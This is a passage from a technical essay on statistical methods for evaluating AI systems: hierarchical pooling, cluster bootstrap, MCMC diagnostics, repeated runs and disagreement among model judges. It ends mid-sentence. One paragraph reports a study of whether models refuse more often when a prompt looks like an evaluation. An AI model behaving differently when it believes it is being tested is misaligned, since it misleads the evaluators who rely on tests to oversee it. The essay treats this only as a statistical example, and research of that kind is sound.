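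The low-data demonstration used GAIA, a test of AI assistants with 165 tasks. Each model attempted each task about ten times, and the whole dataset has 11,650 observations. "Low data" here refers to the small number of runs per task. With 165 tasks, an analyst can learn a lot about how success rates vary between tasks, which makes the estimate for each task more stable. Cochran has few questions and few groups, so it provides less of this information.

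Someone applying the package's published examples to such a small dataset would also need to change the priors. In the coding and reasoning example, the half-normal prior on the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log odds, and thousands of answers easily outweighed it. If $\tau$ were 0.1, a group of four right-or-wrong questions with 50% accuracy would have a weight of about 0.01, so its own answers would barely affect its estimate.

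*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares four methods on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark: ordinary confidence intervals, an item bootstrap, a group bootstrap, and hierarchical Bayesian models. On the agent benchmark, it also varies the amount of data. Ordinary confidence intervals and the item bootstrap ignore groups, and gave biased estimates that could make models look significantly different when they were not. The group bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its point estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. Hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

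This is good evidence that pooling makes estimates more stable, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate. Shrinkage makes estimates stable by design, and always reporting an effect of zero would give the most stable estimate of all. Whether the pooled estimate is closer to the truth depends on how well the common distribution describes the groups.

In the NIST study, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues used simulated data, which can test accuracy directly, and results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. They compared averages of question scores with generalized linear mixed models, which include random effects for questions. The mixed models required more assumptions, but when well specified, they gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, by Llewellyn and Gray, accounts for related prompts by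 grouping them by similarity of meaning and fitting a hierarchical model to the groups. This reduced mean absolute error by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) pools information across questions without Bayesian inference. It models the variation between questions with a mixture of beta distributions, fitted by maximum likelihood, so a few attempts at each question are enough to estimate a system's overall reliability. Its confidence intervals are asymptotic, meaning they become exact only as the data grow.

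An analyst can check a model's assumptions by using it to predict data that were not used to fit it. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) fitted mixed models to AI judges that mark answers in batches, where one verdict can influence later ones. The researchers then collected 100 new batches and simulated 500 datasets from the fitted models. The 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed probabilities of moving from one verdict to another. This check isn't possible for Cochran's comparison because it has no questions left over to predict.

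### A trial with five laboratory tasks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how pooling affects a weak result. In this randomized trial, 77 novices had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. They attempted five biology laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, and only 4 people with language models and 5 without them did so. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

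Nine successes are too few to support much of a conclusion, so Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks, with partial pooling across tasks and a term for each participant's skill. Because participants are crossed with tasks, a participant's success on one task provides information about their chances on the others.

The model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On a log scale, this interval is about half as wide as the original one. The estimate also moved from below 1 to above it. The group with language models had done better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. The new estimate draws on those results as well as the few completions.

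The new estimate is more credible when the tasks are alike. The language models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. If language models help with one kind of task and not the other, an average effect describes neither well. Hong and colleagues found that several alternative statistical models gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

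The hierarchical model can also predict the effect on a new, similar task by drawing an effect from the fitted common distribution. The predicted ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of being above 1. The model estimates the spread of that distribution from only five tasks, and Hong and colleagues chose the model after the trial, so the prediction is more a reason for further study than a finding about biology tasks in general.

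### Resampling whole groups

The cluster bootstrap also accounts for grouping. It resamples whole groups and keeps every observation in each group drawn. Anglin distinguishes this from the hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the observations within each drawn group and tends to give wider intervals. Neither method shrinks a group's estimate towards the others.

When there are many groups, resampling them is a straightforward correction. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks language models on research proposals, using 1,200 paired comparisons from 200 sets of background literature. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 pairs made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. For agents that operate computer applications, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes resampling scenarios, then settings within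 each scenario, then repeated runs. Resampling only the runs would miss most of the uncertainty, because scenarios differ in difficulty.

When there are few groups, their number limits coverage, however many questions each contains. If group means vary continuously, three groups allow at most 75% coverage. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) compares two ways of training agents, using three training runs with different random seeds. It resamples the seeds and then the test items within them. Resampling the items smooths the distribution a little, but there are still only three seeds, and the paper describes its coverage as approximate. It relies more on the new method's lead in all nine combinations of seed and test environment.

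A borderline result can remain uncertain even with 20 groups. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests whether models refuse requests more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. For one difference between models, based on 20 items, the standard large-sample test gave p = 0.050 and a cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.062.

A hierarchical model of the same data gave an interval of 0.39 to 0.94 in log odds, much narrower than the interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.96 implied by the large-sample standard error. A hierarchical model accounts only for the kinds of variation the analyst includes. This one let items differ in how often they prompt a refusal but assumed that the evaluation wording has the same effect on every item, which is likely one reason the interval was narrower. The approximate fitting method may also have narrowed it.

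### What pooling could add to the 13 questions

Cochran published six separate fits but no pooled one, so any account of a pooled fit has to be inferred from the published marks. The least demanding option would be to share only $\sigma$, which would let each group of questions keep its own mean but assume the same spread of differences around each mean.

This calculation uses five groups: the four synthesis questions, the three factual ones, and three pairs of other questions. It keeps the registered priors and gives each criterion its own shared $\sigma$. Numerical integration gives the following results for the primary judge's marks.

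| Criterion | Standard deviation in the registered questions | Standard deviation pooled within groups | Published probability of reaching the threshold | Probability with shared σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 1.41 | 1.49 | 0.440 | 0.46 |
| Cross-paper mapping | 3.10 | 2.34 | 0.938 | 0.99 |
| Groundedness | 1.00 | 2.82 | 0.937 | 0.85 |

Mapping would comfortably pass the 0.95 threshold, and groundedness would fall well short. RAG's lead varied by only 2 points across the three factual questions, but elsewhere it ranged from +5 to −4. If the close agreement on the factual questions was due to chance, the separate fit understates the uncertainty.

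The smaller spread among factual questions may not be luck, because their definite answers leave less room for variation. If the true spreads were equal and the differences normally distributed, the other groups would look at least this much more variable about 9% of the time. That doesn't rule out a shared $\sigma$, but it is rare enough that assuming one isn't safe.

Pooling the means as well would require the question types to be similar. They are similar on structure, at least in the primary judge's marks, where the group means vary less than chance alone would produce, so the estimate of $\tau$ is zero. They differ on mapping, where the wiki led by 6.25 points on the synthesis questions and by zero on the factual ones, which seldom call for links between papers. With $\sigma$ and $\tau$ set to simple estimates from the data, partial pooling would lower the synthesis figure to about 5.8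 and raise the factual one to about 1.0, an advantage for which the marks give no evidence.

Cochran's own labels are a better basis for grouping the questions. Before the run, Cochran labelled eight questions as favouring the wiki: the four synthesis questions, two on conflicting findings and two on policy. Across those eight, the mapping difference is 5.75, with a t interval from 3.67 to 7.83, compared with 1.32 to 11.18 for four questions. The structure difference is again 2.00, with an interval from 0.91 to 3.09. Doubling the number of questions would make it much clearer that the wiki leads on structure, but whether it leads by at least 2 points would be as uncertain as before. The eight-question analysis would also address a broader question than the registered prediction.

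Pooling across criteria would be harder to defend. The wiki led on mapping and trailed on groundedness, so a common mean would have little meaning. The marks on different criteria also come from the same answers, so their errors may be correlated.

A model of both judges could separate disagreement between judges from variation between questions. For one criterion, the difference on question $q$ according to judge $k$ would be

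$$d_{qk}=\mu+u_q+v_k+e_{qk},$$

where $u_q$ is the question's effect, $v_k$ is the judge's general tendency to favour one system, and $e_{qk}$ is whatever remains. A standard analysis of variance gives rough estimates. For mapping on the four synthesis questions, the variance between questions is about 6.0 and the remainder about 1.1. For groundedness on the three factual questions, the remainder is about 16, and the estimated variance between questions is zero. Asking more questions would be the best way to sharpen the mapping result, while the groundedness result also needs more judges or a more precise rubric. Cochran's fits to averaged marks cannot show this.

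But two judges provide only one comparison for estimating how much judges differ in general. Because each judge marked each answer once, $e_{qk}$ also combines the judge's stable opinion of an answer with random variation in marking. The paper reports the second judge's signed differences only for the seven registered questions, so fitting the model to all 13 would require the deposited judgment files.

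The model would also have to assume that both judges are measuring the same quality. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, fitted a hierarchical ordinal model with separate terms for each judge's severity and ability to tell good answers from bad. They had far more data, with 85,000 ratings per benchmark from each of four open-weight judges. They also had the judges rate answers already known to be right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, right answers scored only 1.59 points higher than wrong ones when the judges did not have the correct answer, compared with 3.30 points when they did. Their model's convergence diagnostics were good and did not reveal this weakness.

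## What R-hat and effective sample size certify

Convergence diagnostics, like the ones Guerra and colleagues reported, check whether software has calculated a model's posterior accurately. Cochran gives two of them for the Bayesian robustness check. R-hat, which compares several runs of the same calculation, was at most 1.003, where 1 is ideal. Effective sample size (ESS), which measures how precisely the runs estimate the posterior, was at least 1,907. Both values are good, but a high ESS does not mean there was much evidence, since each fit used only three or four paired differences.

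### Why software samples from a posterior

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the height of the posterior at any point, up to an unknown constant factor. Finding that constant means adding up the heights over all possible parameter values. With 100 trial values per parameter, two parameters need 10,000 calculations and 20 parameters need $10^{40}$. Software therefore draws a sample of parameter values from the posterior. The share of draws in which $\mu$ is at least 0, for example, estimates the posterior probability that $\mu \ge 0$.

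The draws form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each draw depends only on the one before. In the simplest version, the algorithm proposes a small random move. If the posterior is higher at the new point, the chain moves there. If it is 40% as high, the chain moves with probability 0.4 and otherwise repeats the current value as the next draw. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the two heights, so the unknown constant cancels. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

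Early draws depend on where the chain started, so software discards the draws from a warm-up period, during which it also tunes its settings. Cochran ran four chains, discarded the first 2,000 draws of each and kept the next 2,000, which left 8,000 draws in total.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids the slow exploration of small random moves by treating the current parameter values as the position of a ball on a surface that is lowest where the posterior is highest. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path in short steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. If the path is too short, the next draw is close to the last one. If it is too long, the ball rolls back towards its start, wasting computation. The No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS), which Cochran used, chooses the length automatically. It extends the path forwards or backwards in time by 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, stops when the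 path starts to double back, and picks the next draw from the points along it (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011, *The No-U-Turn Sampler*).

Successive draws in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are still correlated because each path starts at the previous draw, and its starting momentum limits how far it can move into regions of lower probability density.

### Comparing chains with R-hat

If several chains start in different places and have all converged, they should look alike. Suppose there are $M$ chains with $L$ draws each, and chain $m$ has mean $\bar\mu_m$ and variance $s_m^2$. With $\bar\mu$ as the mean of all the draws, the within-chain variance $W$, the between-chain variance $B$ and R-hat are

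$$W=\frac1M\sum_m s_m^2,\qquad B=\frac{L}{M-1}\sum_m(\bar\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2,\qquad \hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{L-1}{L}W+\frac1L B}{W}}.$$

The numerator of R-hat estimates the posterior variance from all the chains together. If the chains are in different places, this estimate is larger than the variance within a typical chain, and R-hat rises above 1.

If three chains have a mean of 1.8 and a fourth has a mean of 2.2, and each chain has 2,000 draws with a variance of 1.44, then $W=1.44$, the variance of the four means is 0.04, and $B=2{,}000\times0.04=80$. R-hat is $\sqrt{(1.439+0.04)/1.44}$, or about 1.014.

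Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed R-hat in 1992 and interpreted it as the factor by which the spread of the draws might shrink if the chains ran forever. Running the chains longer seemed to offer little benefit once R-hat reached 1.1, so 1.1 became the usual upper limit. The imaginary chains above would easily meet that limit.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* why an R-hat limit of 1.1 is too loose. All the chains can move towards the centre of the posterior at first and spread out again later, so R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before the chains converge. R-hat dips below 1.01 too early much less often, and the paper recommends that limit along with at least four chains.

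The original R-hat misses drift when all four chains drift upwards together, because their means are similar. Split R-hat, introduced in 2013, catches this by cutting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains. It still misses a chain with the right mean and the wrong spread. Vehtari and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of four chains in which one chain had a third of the variance of the others, and split R-hat was well under 1.1 every time. Split R-hat also fails when the posterior has infinite variance, because $W$ and $B$ are then meaningless.

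Their version makes two changes. Rank-normalising replaces each draw with a score based on its rank $r$ among all $S$ draws,

$$z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r-3/8}{S+1/4}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. An extreme draw then counts as the highest or lowest, however extreme it is. (The plus sign in the denominator comes from a 2021 correction by Vehtari and colleagues, and makes the scores symmetric.) Folding replaces each draw with its distance from the median before ranking, so a chain that is too narrow has unusually small values. The reported R-hat is the larger of the ordinary and folded results.

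The table gives the smallest faults that R-hat detected in their simulations with normally distributed draws. The last row uses folding.

| Fault | Limit of 1.01 | Limit of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All chains drift the same way | Drift is 2% of the total variance | Drift is 30% of the total variance |
| One chain has the wrong mean | Off by a third of a standard deviation | Off by a full standard deviation |
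| One chain is too narrow | Three-quarters of the others' standard deviation | A quarter of the others' standard deviation |

Cochran's maximum R-hat is 1.003, so any such faults are probably small. With an ESS of about 1,900, random variation between chains without faults would typically give an R-hat of about 1.002.

### Counting effective draws

Chains can agree and still contain too few draws to be useful. If $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart, the effective sample size is

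$$\text{ESS}=\frac{ML}{1+2\sum_{t\ge1}\rho_t}.$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between neighbouring draws, 0.36 two steps apart, 0.216 three steps apart, and so on. These correlations add up to 1.5, so the denominator is 4, and 8,000 draws are equivalent to 2,000 independent ones, which is close to the lowest ESS in Cochran's fits. If neighbouring draws tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean, the correlations can be negative and ESS can exceed the number of draws.

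The formula uses estimated correlations, and software has to cut off the sum before noise dominates the estimates. The version by Vehtari and colleagues also uses the variation between chains. If the posterior has two separate peaks and each chain is stuck on one, the estimated ESS is close to 2, even with thousands of draws. An estimate from a single chain could be far too high.

The usual minimum is 400 effective draws because R-hat's variance estimates are unreliable unless each half-chain contains about 50, and four chains have eight halves. Vehtari and colleagues also found from experience and simulations that 400 is typically enough for a stable estimate of the simulation error. In *Rhat*, the documentation for a software package, Burkner and Vehtari give the same minimum as about 100 effective draws per chain.

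A single chain can have different ESS values for different quantities. A sampler may move quickly through the middle of a posterior but rarely reach its tails, so it estimates the mean precisely but not the ends of a credible interval. Bulk ESS, computed from the rank-normalised draws, measures sampling efficiency in the middle of the posterior. Tail ESS is the smaller of the ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

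### Simulation error beside the 0.95 threshold

ESS gives the simulation error, which is how much a published figure would vary if the same analysis were rerun with different random numbers. For a posterior mean, the standard error is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of ESS. Groundedness on the primary judge's marks has a posterior standard deviation of about 1.2, so with an ESS of 1,907 the error is about 0.03. This is enough to explain the difference between Cochran's published mean of +1.808 and the +1.83 given by numerical integration.

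A posterior probability $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/\text{ESS}}$. For the published groundedness probability of 0.937, that is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.937\times0.063}{1907}}\approx0.0056,$$

or just over half a percentage point. The 0.95 threshold for "strongly corroborated" is 1.3 points away, or 2.3 standard errors. The primary judge's mapping result, 0.938, is 2.2 standard errors below the threshold.

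Numerical integration, which has no simulation error, puts groundedness at 0.943, closer to the 0.95 threshold than the published figure. With an ESS of 1,907, a rerun with a new random seed would reach the threshold about 9% of the time. The primary judge's mapping result, with an exact value of 0.938, would reach it about 1.5% of the time. Averaged mapping, with an exact value of 0.964, would almost never fall below it. Cochran fixed the random seed, which lets others reproduce the published figures but does not make them more accurate.

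These calculations assume that 1,907 is the right ESS for these probabilities. It is the lowest value across all the fits, and the paper does not specify whether it is bulk or tail ESS. For a probability of 0.937, the threshold of 0 is at about the 6% quantile of the posterior, so tail ESS is more relevant. An analyst can also calculate the ESS for the probability itself by recording each draw as 1 if it is at or above the threshold and 0 otherwise, then applying the ESS formula to those values.

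At the minimum ESS of 400, the simulation standard error for a probability near 0.94 is 1.2 points, large enough that a rerun would move groundedness across the threshold 27% of the time. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point would require an ESS of about 56,000, but that many draws take very little compute for a model with two parameters.

### Running the sampler with no data

If an analyst deleted all the scores and ran Cochran's model, the posterior would be the same as the prior. The chains would return a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 4 for $\mu$, and a 31% chance that the wiki leads by at least 2 points. R-hat would still be very close to 1 and ESS would be in the thousands, because the prior is easy to sample: it is smooth and single-peaked, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are independent.

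Good diagnostics therefore show that the draws represent the posterior of the model the analyst wrote down. They are not evidence that the model is right, the prior is reasonable or there are enough questions. If Cochran had run every chain 100 times longer, ESS would have risen to about 190,000 and the simulation error would have fallen to a tenth of its size. The 95% credible interval for groundedness would still have been about −0.8 to 4.1, because only more questions can narrow it.

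R-hat and effective sample size also don't detect mistakes in the prior. If someone mistook the standard deviation in N(0, 4) for a variance, the chains would converge just as well, but to the wrong posterior.

In the diagnostics that Guerra and colleagues published, ESS has little to do with the amount of data. Their main models used up to 340,000 ratings per benchmark. The figures below are the worst values for the parameter that measures how each judge reacts to seeing other agents' answers.

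| Fit, each with 8,000 draws | Lowest bulk ESS | Lowest tail ESS | Largest R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 374 | 607 | 1.008 |
| MMLU-Pro | 578 | 942 | 1.003 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 1,460 | 1.003 |
| TruthfulQA with GPT-4o as a fifth judge | 8,372 | 5,913 | 1.000 |

All three main fits have a lower bulk ESS than the 1,907 that Cochran obtained from three or four differences. Large hierarchical models are harder to sample, so their draws are more strongly correlated. The bulk ESS of 374 is below the usual minimum, but this has little practical effect because the simulation error of the mean is 5.2% of the posterior standard deviation instead of 5.0%. The fit with GPT-4o has a bulk ESS above the number of draws, but its tail ESS is considerably lower.

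Guerra and colleagues report tail ESS because their conclusions depend on whether credible intervals exclude zero, and the ends of those intervals are in the tails. With a tail ESS of 607, the reported 2.5% quantile could plausibly be anywhere from about the true 1.3% quantile to the true 3.8% quantile. This uncertainty affects their conclusions only when an interval ends close to zero.

### Divergences and the funnel

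The no-data run goes smoothly only because Cochran's model is so simple. In a hierarchical model, the group means $\mu_j$ can be far apart when the spread between groups, $\tau$, is large, but they must all be almost equal to the common mean $m$ when $\tau$ is close to zero. A plot of one group mean against $\log\tau$ therefore looks like a funnel, wide where $\tau$ is large and narrow where it is close to zero. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (Betancourt and Girolami, 2013) uses a hierarchical model with no data as its example of this shape.

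NUTS uses one step size everywhere, and no single size suits the whole funnel. If we ignore the data and any rescaling of the parameters, steps must be shorter than $2\tau$ to be stable. That limit is 4 where $\tau=2$ and 0.04 where $\tau=0.02$. If the steps are too long, the calculated path moves rapidly away from the true one. The software records a divergent transition, or divergence, when the resulting error passes a set threshold.

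Many groups with plenty of data can rule out small values of $\tau$ and remove the neck, but a few groups usually cannot. In the invented example with three groups of questions, the data were 0.73 times as probable with $\tau=0$ as with $\tau=1$, so a sampler would have to explore both the neck and the mouth.

Divergences help locate sampling problems. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry et al., 2017) plots them for the eight-schools model of SAT coaching, where they cluster as $\tau$ approaches zero. Vehtari and colleagues fitted the same model with cautious settings and still had many divergences. From 4,000 draws, $\tau$ had a bulk ESS of only 67 and a tail ESS of 82.

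The usual remedy is to rewrite the model in non-centred form:

$$\eta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad \mu_j=m+\tau\eta_j.$$

This form describes the same groups, but the sampler now explores $\eta_j$, whose prior has the same width whatever $\tau$ is. For the eight schools, the change removed every divergence, brought R-hat below 1.01 and raised ESS above 400. Guerra and colleagues also needed the non-centred form to fit their full-size model, and had no divergences with it. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* (2026) discusses how to get equivalent behaviour by changing the sampler's settings instead of the model.

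The non-centred form can make sampling worse when each group has a lot of data. The data then determine $\mu_j$ fairly precisely, so $\eta_j$ has to change whenever $\tau$ does, and the funnel reappears in the new coordinates. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026), in *Sampling the Funnel*, note that neither form is adequate when some groups have plenty of data and others have little. For evaluations with a few questions per group, the non-centred form is the natural first choice. Betancourt and Girolami point out that when the original form works better, there is often enough data to make partial pooling unnecessary.

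Cochran's model also has a mild funnel. For groundedness, the standard deviation of $\mu$ rises from 0.57 when $\sigma=1$ to 2.34 when $\sigma=5$. The scatter in the data rules out values of $\sigma$ near zero, so the funnel has no deep neck. When all the differences are identical, as they were for conflict awareness on the factual questions, the model has no valid posterior. The chains would then keep drifting toward $\sigma=0$, and the analyst would probably notice the problem from the poor diagnostics.

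### Chains that agree on the wrong answer

R-hat compares chains only with each other, so it can miss a region of the posterior that no chain has visited. Starting the chains far apart reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Vehtari and colleagues produced such a failure with the original form of the eight-schools model. They ran four chains of 400,000 iterations, discarded the first half of each, and kept every 200th draw of the rest. R-hat and ESS looked fine, but all four chains had failed in the same way to explore the narrowest part of the funnel. The posterior mean was more than three standard deviations from the estimate obtained with the non-centred form. Keeping so few draws also hid the long stretches in which a chain was stuck, which would otherwise have raised R-hat.

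Several divergences and a low energy Bayesian fraction of missing information (E-BFMI) did reveal the problem. E-BFMI measures whether the random pushes vary enough to carry the sampler into all parts of the posterior, and Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida give 0.3 as the usual lower limit. A few divergences are therefore a reason to investigate even when R-hat is 1.00. Betancourt and Girolami recommend running at least one extra chain with a smaller step size to see whether the results change.

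Simulation-based calibration is a more demanding test. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from them, fits the model and records where the true value ranks among the posterior draws. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. The test can expose a bias that all the chains share, but it still tests only the calculation, because the simulated data come from the model and prior under test.

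### When a grid is enough

With two parameters, an analyst can avoid these problems by calculating the posterior directly. The simplest way is to lay a grid over $\mu$ and $\sigma$, multiply the prior by the likelihood at each point, and divide by the total. The probability that $\mu\ge2$ is then the sum of these values over the points where $\mu\ge2$. A 400-by-400 grid needs 160,000 evaluations, which take a fraction of a second.

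Cochran's model is even easier. For any fixed $\sigma$, the posterior for $\mu$ is a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, so only $\sigma$ needs a grid, and a few hundred values are enough. The analyst should extend the grid until the posterior is negligible at its edges, then halve the spacing and confirm that the answer stays the same. This calculation uses no random seed and has no simulation error, which is useful when a verdict depends on whether a probability is 0.943 or 0.950.

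Sampling is worthwhile when the model has more than a few parameters that formulas cannot eliminate. A heavy-tailed likelihood adds only one parameter, so a grid in three dimensions would still work. A model with separate terms for every question, judge and answer has far too many parameters for a grid. An evaluator may also prefer to sample a simple model because the same code will still run if the model grows. The evaluator can then check the sampler's answer for the simple model against an exact one from a single grid calculation.

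## What the two checks add when there are three or four questions

A mean difference, a bootstrap interval above zero and a high posterior probability can look like three pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. A reader who sees them together might reason like this:

1. The questions represent the ones evaluators care about.
2. The marks measure the quality of the answers.
3. The bootstrap and the Bayesian model could have disagreed.
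4. They agree.

The difference is therefore robust.

Cochran does not make this argument. The paper notes that the two checks agree on direction but not on which results clear their thresholds, and for the synthesis questions it prefers the simpler check of leaving out one question at a time. But reporting both checks invites readers to make the argument, and with three or four questions almost every step of it is weak.

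### More runs or more questions

Cochran expected the synthesis questions to favour the wiki, so they represent a narrow population at best, and there are only four of them. An evaluator who can't write more questions might ask each system the same ones several times. This averages out random variation in the answers, but it doesn't show how the systems would do on other questions.

Suppose each system answers every question $R$ times, and the evaluator averages the differences within each question before averaging over the n questions. The variance of the final mean is

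$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac1n\left(\sigma_Q^2+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between runs on the same question. More runs shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* makes the same distinction, and notes that the noise from the choice of questions cannot be reduced on a fixed set.

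Cochran's single run per question can't separate the two variances. For illustration, suppose that three-quarters of the 1.73 variance of the differences in averaged structure marks lies between questions.

| Questions | Runs per question | Answers per system | Standard error | 95% t interval, either side of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.66 | ±2.09 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.59 | ±1.87 |
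| 4 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.57 | ±1.81 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.46 | ±1.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.29 | ±0.62 |

Twenty answers per system are far more informative when they come from 20 questions than when they come from five runs on four questions. This is partly because the t multiplier depends on the number of questions, so it stays at 3.18 however many times the systems answer the same four.

Three-quarters is a realistic share for at least one kind of task. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two prompts. For the median model, unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. On average, a model either always or never solved about 80% of the problems, so repeated runs had little variation to average out. Most of the models ran at a low temperature, the setting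 that controls how random their answers are, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one.

Treating repeated runs as if they were new questions is a more serious mistake. When Zhou and colleagues treated a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. With correct intervals, they could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard. The error would be larger with five runs on four questions, because the analyst would also use the t multiplier for 20 observations instead of four. If runs were as alike as in that study, the interval would be roughly a third of its proper width.

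Running each question two or three times is still worthwhile, because that is enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from the runs, and an extra answer usually costs much less than an extra question. Five runs per problem would be the best use of a budget, by Zhou and colleagues' cost formula, if each new problem cost as much as about 88 answers.

Cochran's comparison has another source of variation that more runs or questions would not average out. Claude Opus 4.7 compiled the wiki once, and every wiki answer depends on that compilation. A second compilation might have linked the papers better or worse, which would have shifted many of the answers together.

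### When judges disagree

On the factual question where the two judges scored different systems higher, the primary judge gave RAG a 9 for groundedness and the wiki a 6, while the second judge gave RAG a 4 and the wiki a 10. The average difference (RAG minus wiki) is −1.5, which is far from both the primary judge's +3 and the second judge's −6.

On the three factual questions, the second judge's differences were +3, −6 and +1. Their mean is −0.67, so this judge's marks alone would have refuted the groundedness prediction. Their bootstrap interval runs from −6 to 3, compared with 1 to 3 for the primary judge.

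The two judges' groundedness marks had a rank correlation of only 0.04. The second judge gave marks 2.27 higher on average, but that generosity does not explain the low correlation. A constant difference between judges cancels when we subtract one system's mark from the other's, and the judges' paired differences over the 13 questions still had a correlation of only 0.32.

The judges agreed much more on cross-paper mapping, which requires links between at least two papers. A judge can more or less count those links, whereas groundedness calls for an overall impression. Cochran suggests that concrete definitions may make judges more reliable, but four criteria are too few to establish that.

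A judge may also mark the same answer differently on another occasion. Cochran later had both judges mark the wiki's answers again, beside those of a different RAG system. On the four synthesis questions, the primary judge's mean structure mark for the wiki stayed at 9.00, while the second judge's fell from 10.00 to 9.25. That lowered the two judges' average by 0.375, the same amount by which structure had missed its threshold in the main comparison. Either random variation or the change of comparison system could have caused the drop.

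Asking more questions does not remove a judge's influence. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two research assistants, from Google and OpenAI, on 65 questions. The difference between them was significant in a permutation test when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge (p = 0.003), but not when Gemini 3 Flash was (p = 0.219). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that error from the scoring method shrinks only if evaluators average over several scoring methods.

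A panel of judges can agree and still be wrong. Hardy and Kim found that models' ratings of school lessons correlated more strongly with each other than with expert ratings. Relying on unanimous verdicts made the ratings an even worse match for pupils' learning gains.

### A false advantage from cut-off passages

Cochran also ran an unregistered analysis of citations. Claude Opus 4.7 split each answer into separate claims, and GPT-5.4 checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. In the first version of the results, the cited passages supported 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims and 18.9% of RAG's.

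The sample was large by the standards of this comparison, with 241 cited claims from the wiki and 132 from RAG. If we treat the claims as independent, a 95% interval for the wiki's advantage runs from about 12 to 30 percentage points. A bootstrap and a Bayesian model with a weak prior would have given similar answers.

The wiki's advantage came from a programming error. The scoring script cut every passage to its first 1,500 characters before sending it to GPT-5.4. RAG's passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki's about 430, so the cut affected 128 of RAG's 132 claims and none of the wiki's. With full passages, 53.8% of RAG's claims and 41.5% of the wiki's were supported, which put RAG about 12 points ahead.

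Repeating the analysis would not have exposed the error either. When Cochran reran the scorer with the cut still in place, only 19 of the 132 RAG verdicts changed. The error showed up when two people checked a sample of 100 claims. They agreed with each other on 94, but the scorer's verdicts matched one person's on only 54 and the other's on only 50. By their labels, the passages supported 78% of RAG's sampled claims and either 78% or 86% of the wiki's, which does not establish a difference in either direction.

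The error did not affect the registered groundedness result, because the judges in that part of the study saw the full passages. But an interval is computed from the marks as recorded, so it cannot reveal a fault in how the software produced them.

### Correcting a judge with human marks

Researchers often check a model judge against a sample of human marks and then, if agreement is high, analyse the judge's marks as if people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, this practice produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, and the rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

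A likely reason is that random errors in a judge's marks widen the intervals and partly mask any bias. A precise judge with a slight bias towards one system produces consistent differences, so the bias looks like a real effect in a test.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six model judges marked the essays, and their average marks agreed with human marks at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers usually call "substantial" agreement. The difference between topics was highly significant in the judges' marks (p = 0.0002) but not in the human marks, which covered every essay (p = 0.47).

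Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human marks to correct this kind of error. People mark a random sample of the items, and the analyst uses the gap between their marks and the judge's to adjust the result for the full set. Let $\tilde d$ be the judge's paired difference on a question and $d$ the human one. If people mark $m$ questions and leave $U$ unmarked, the general estimator given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) becomes

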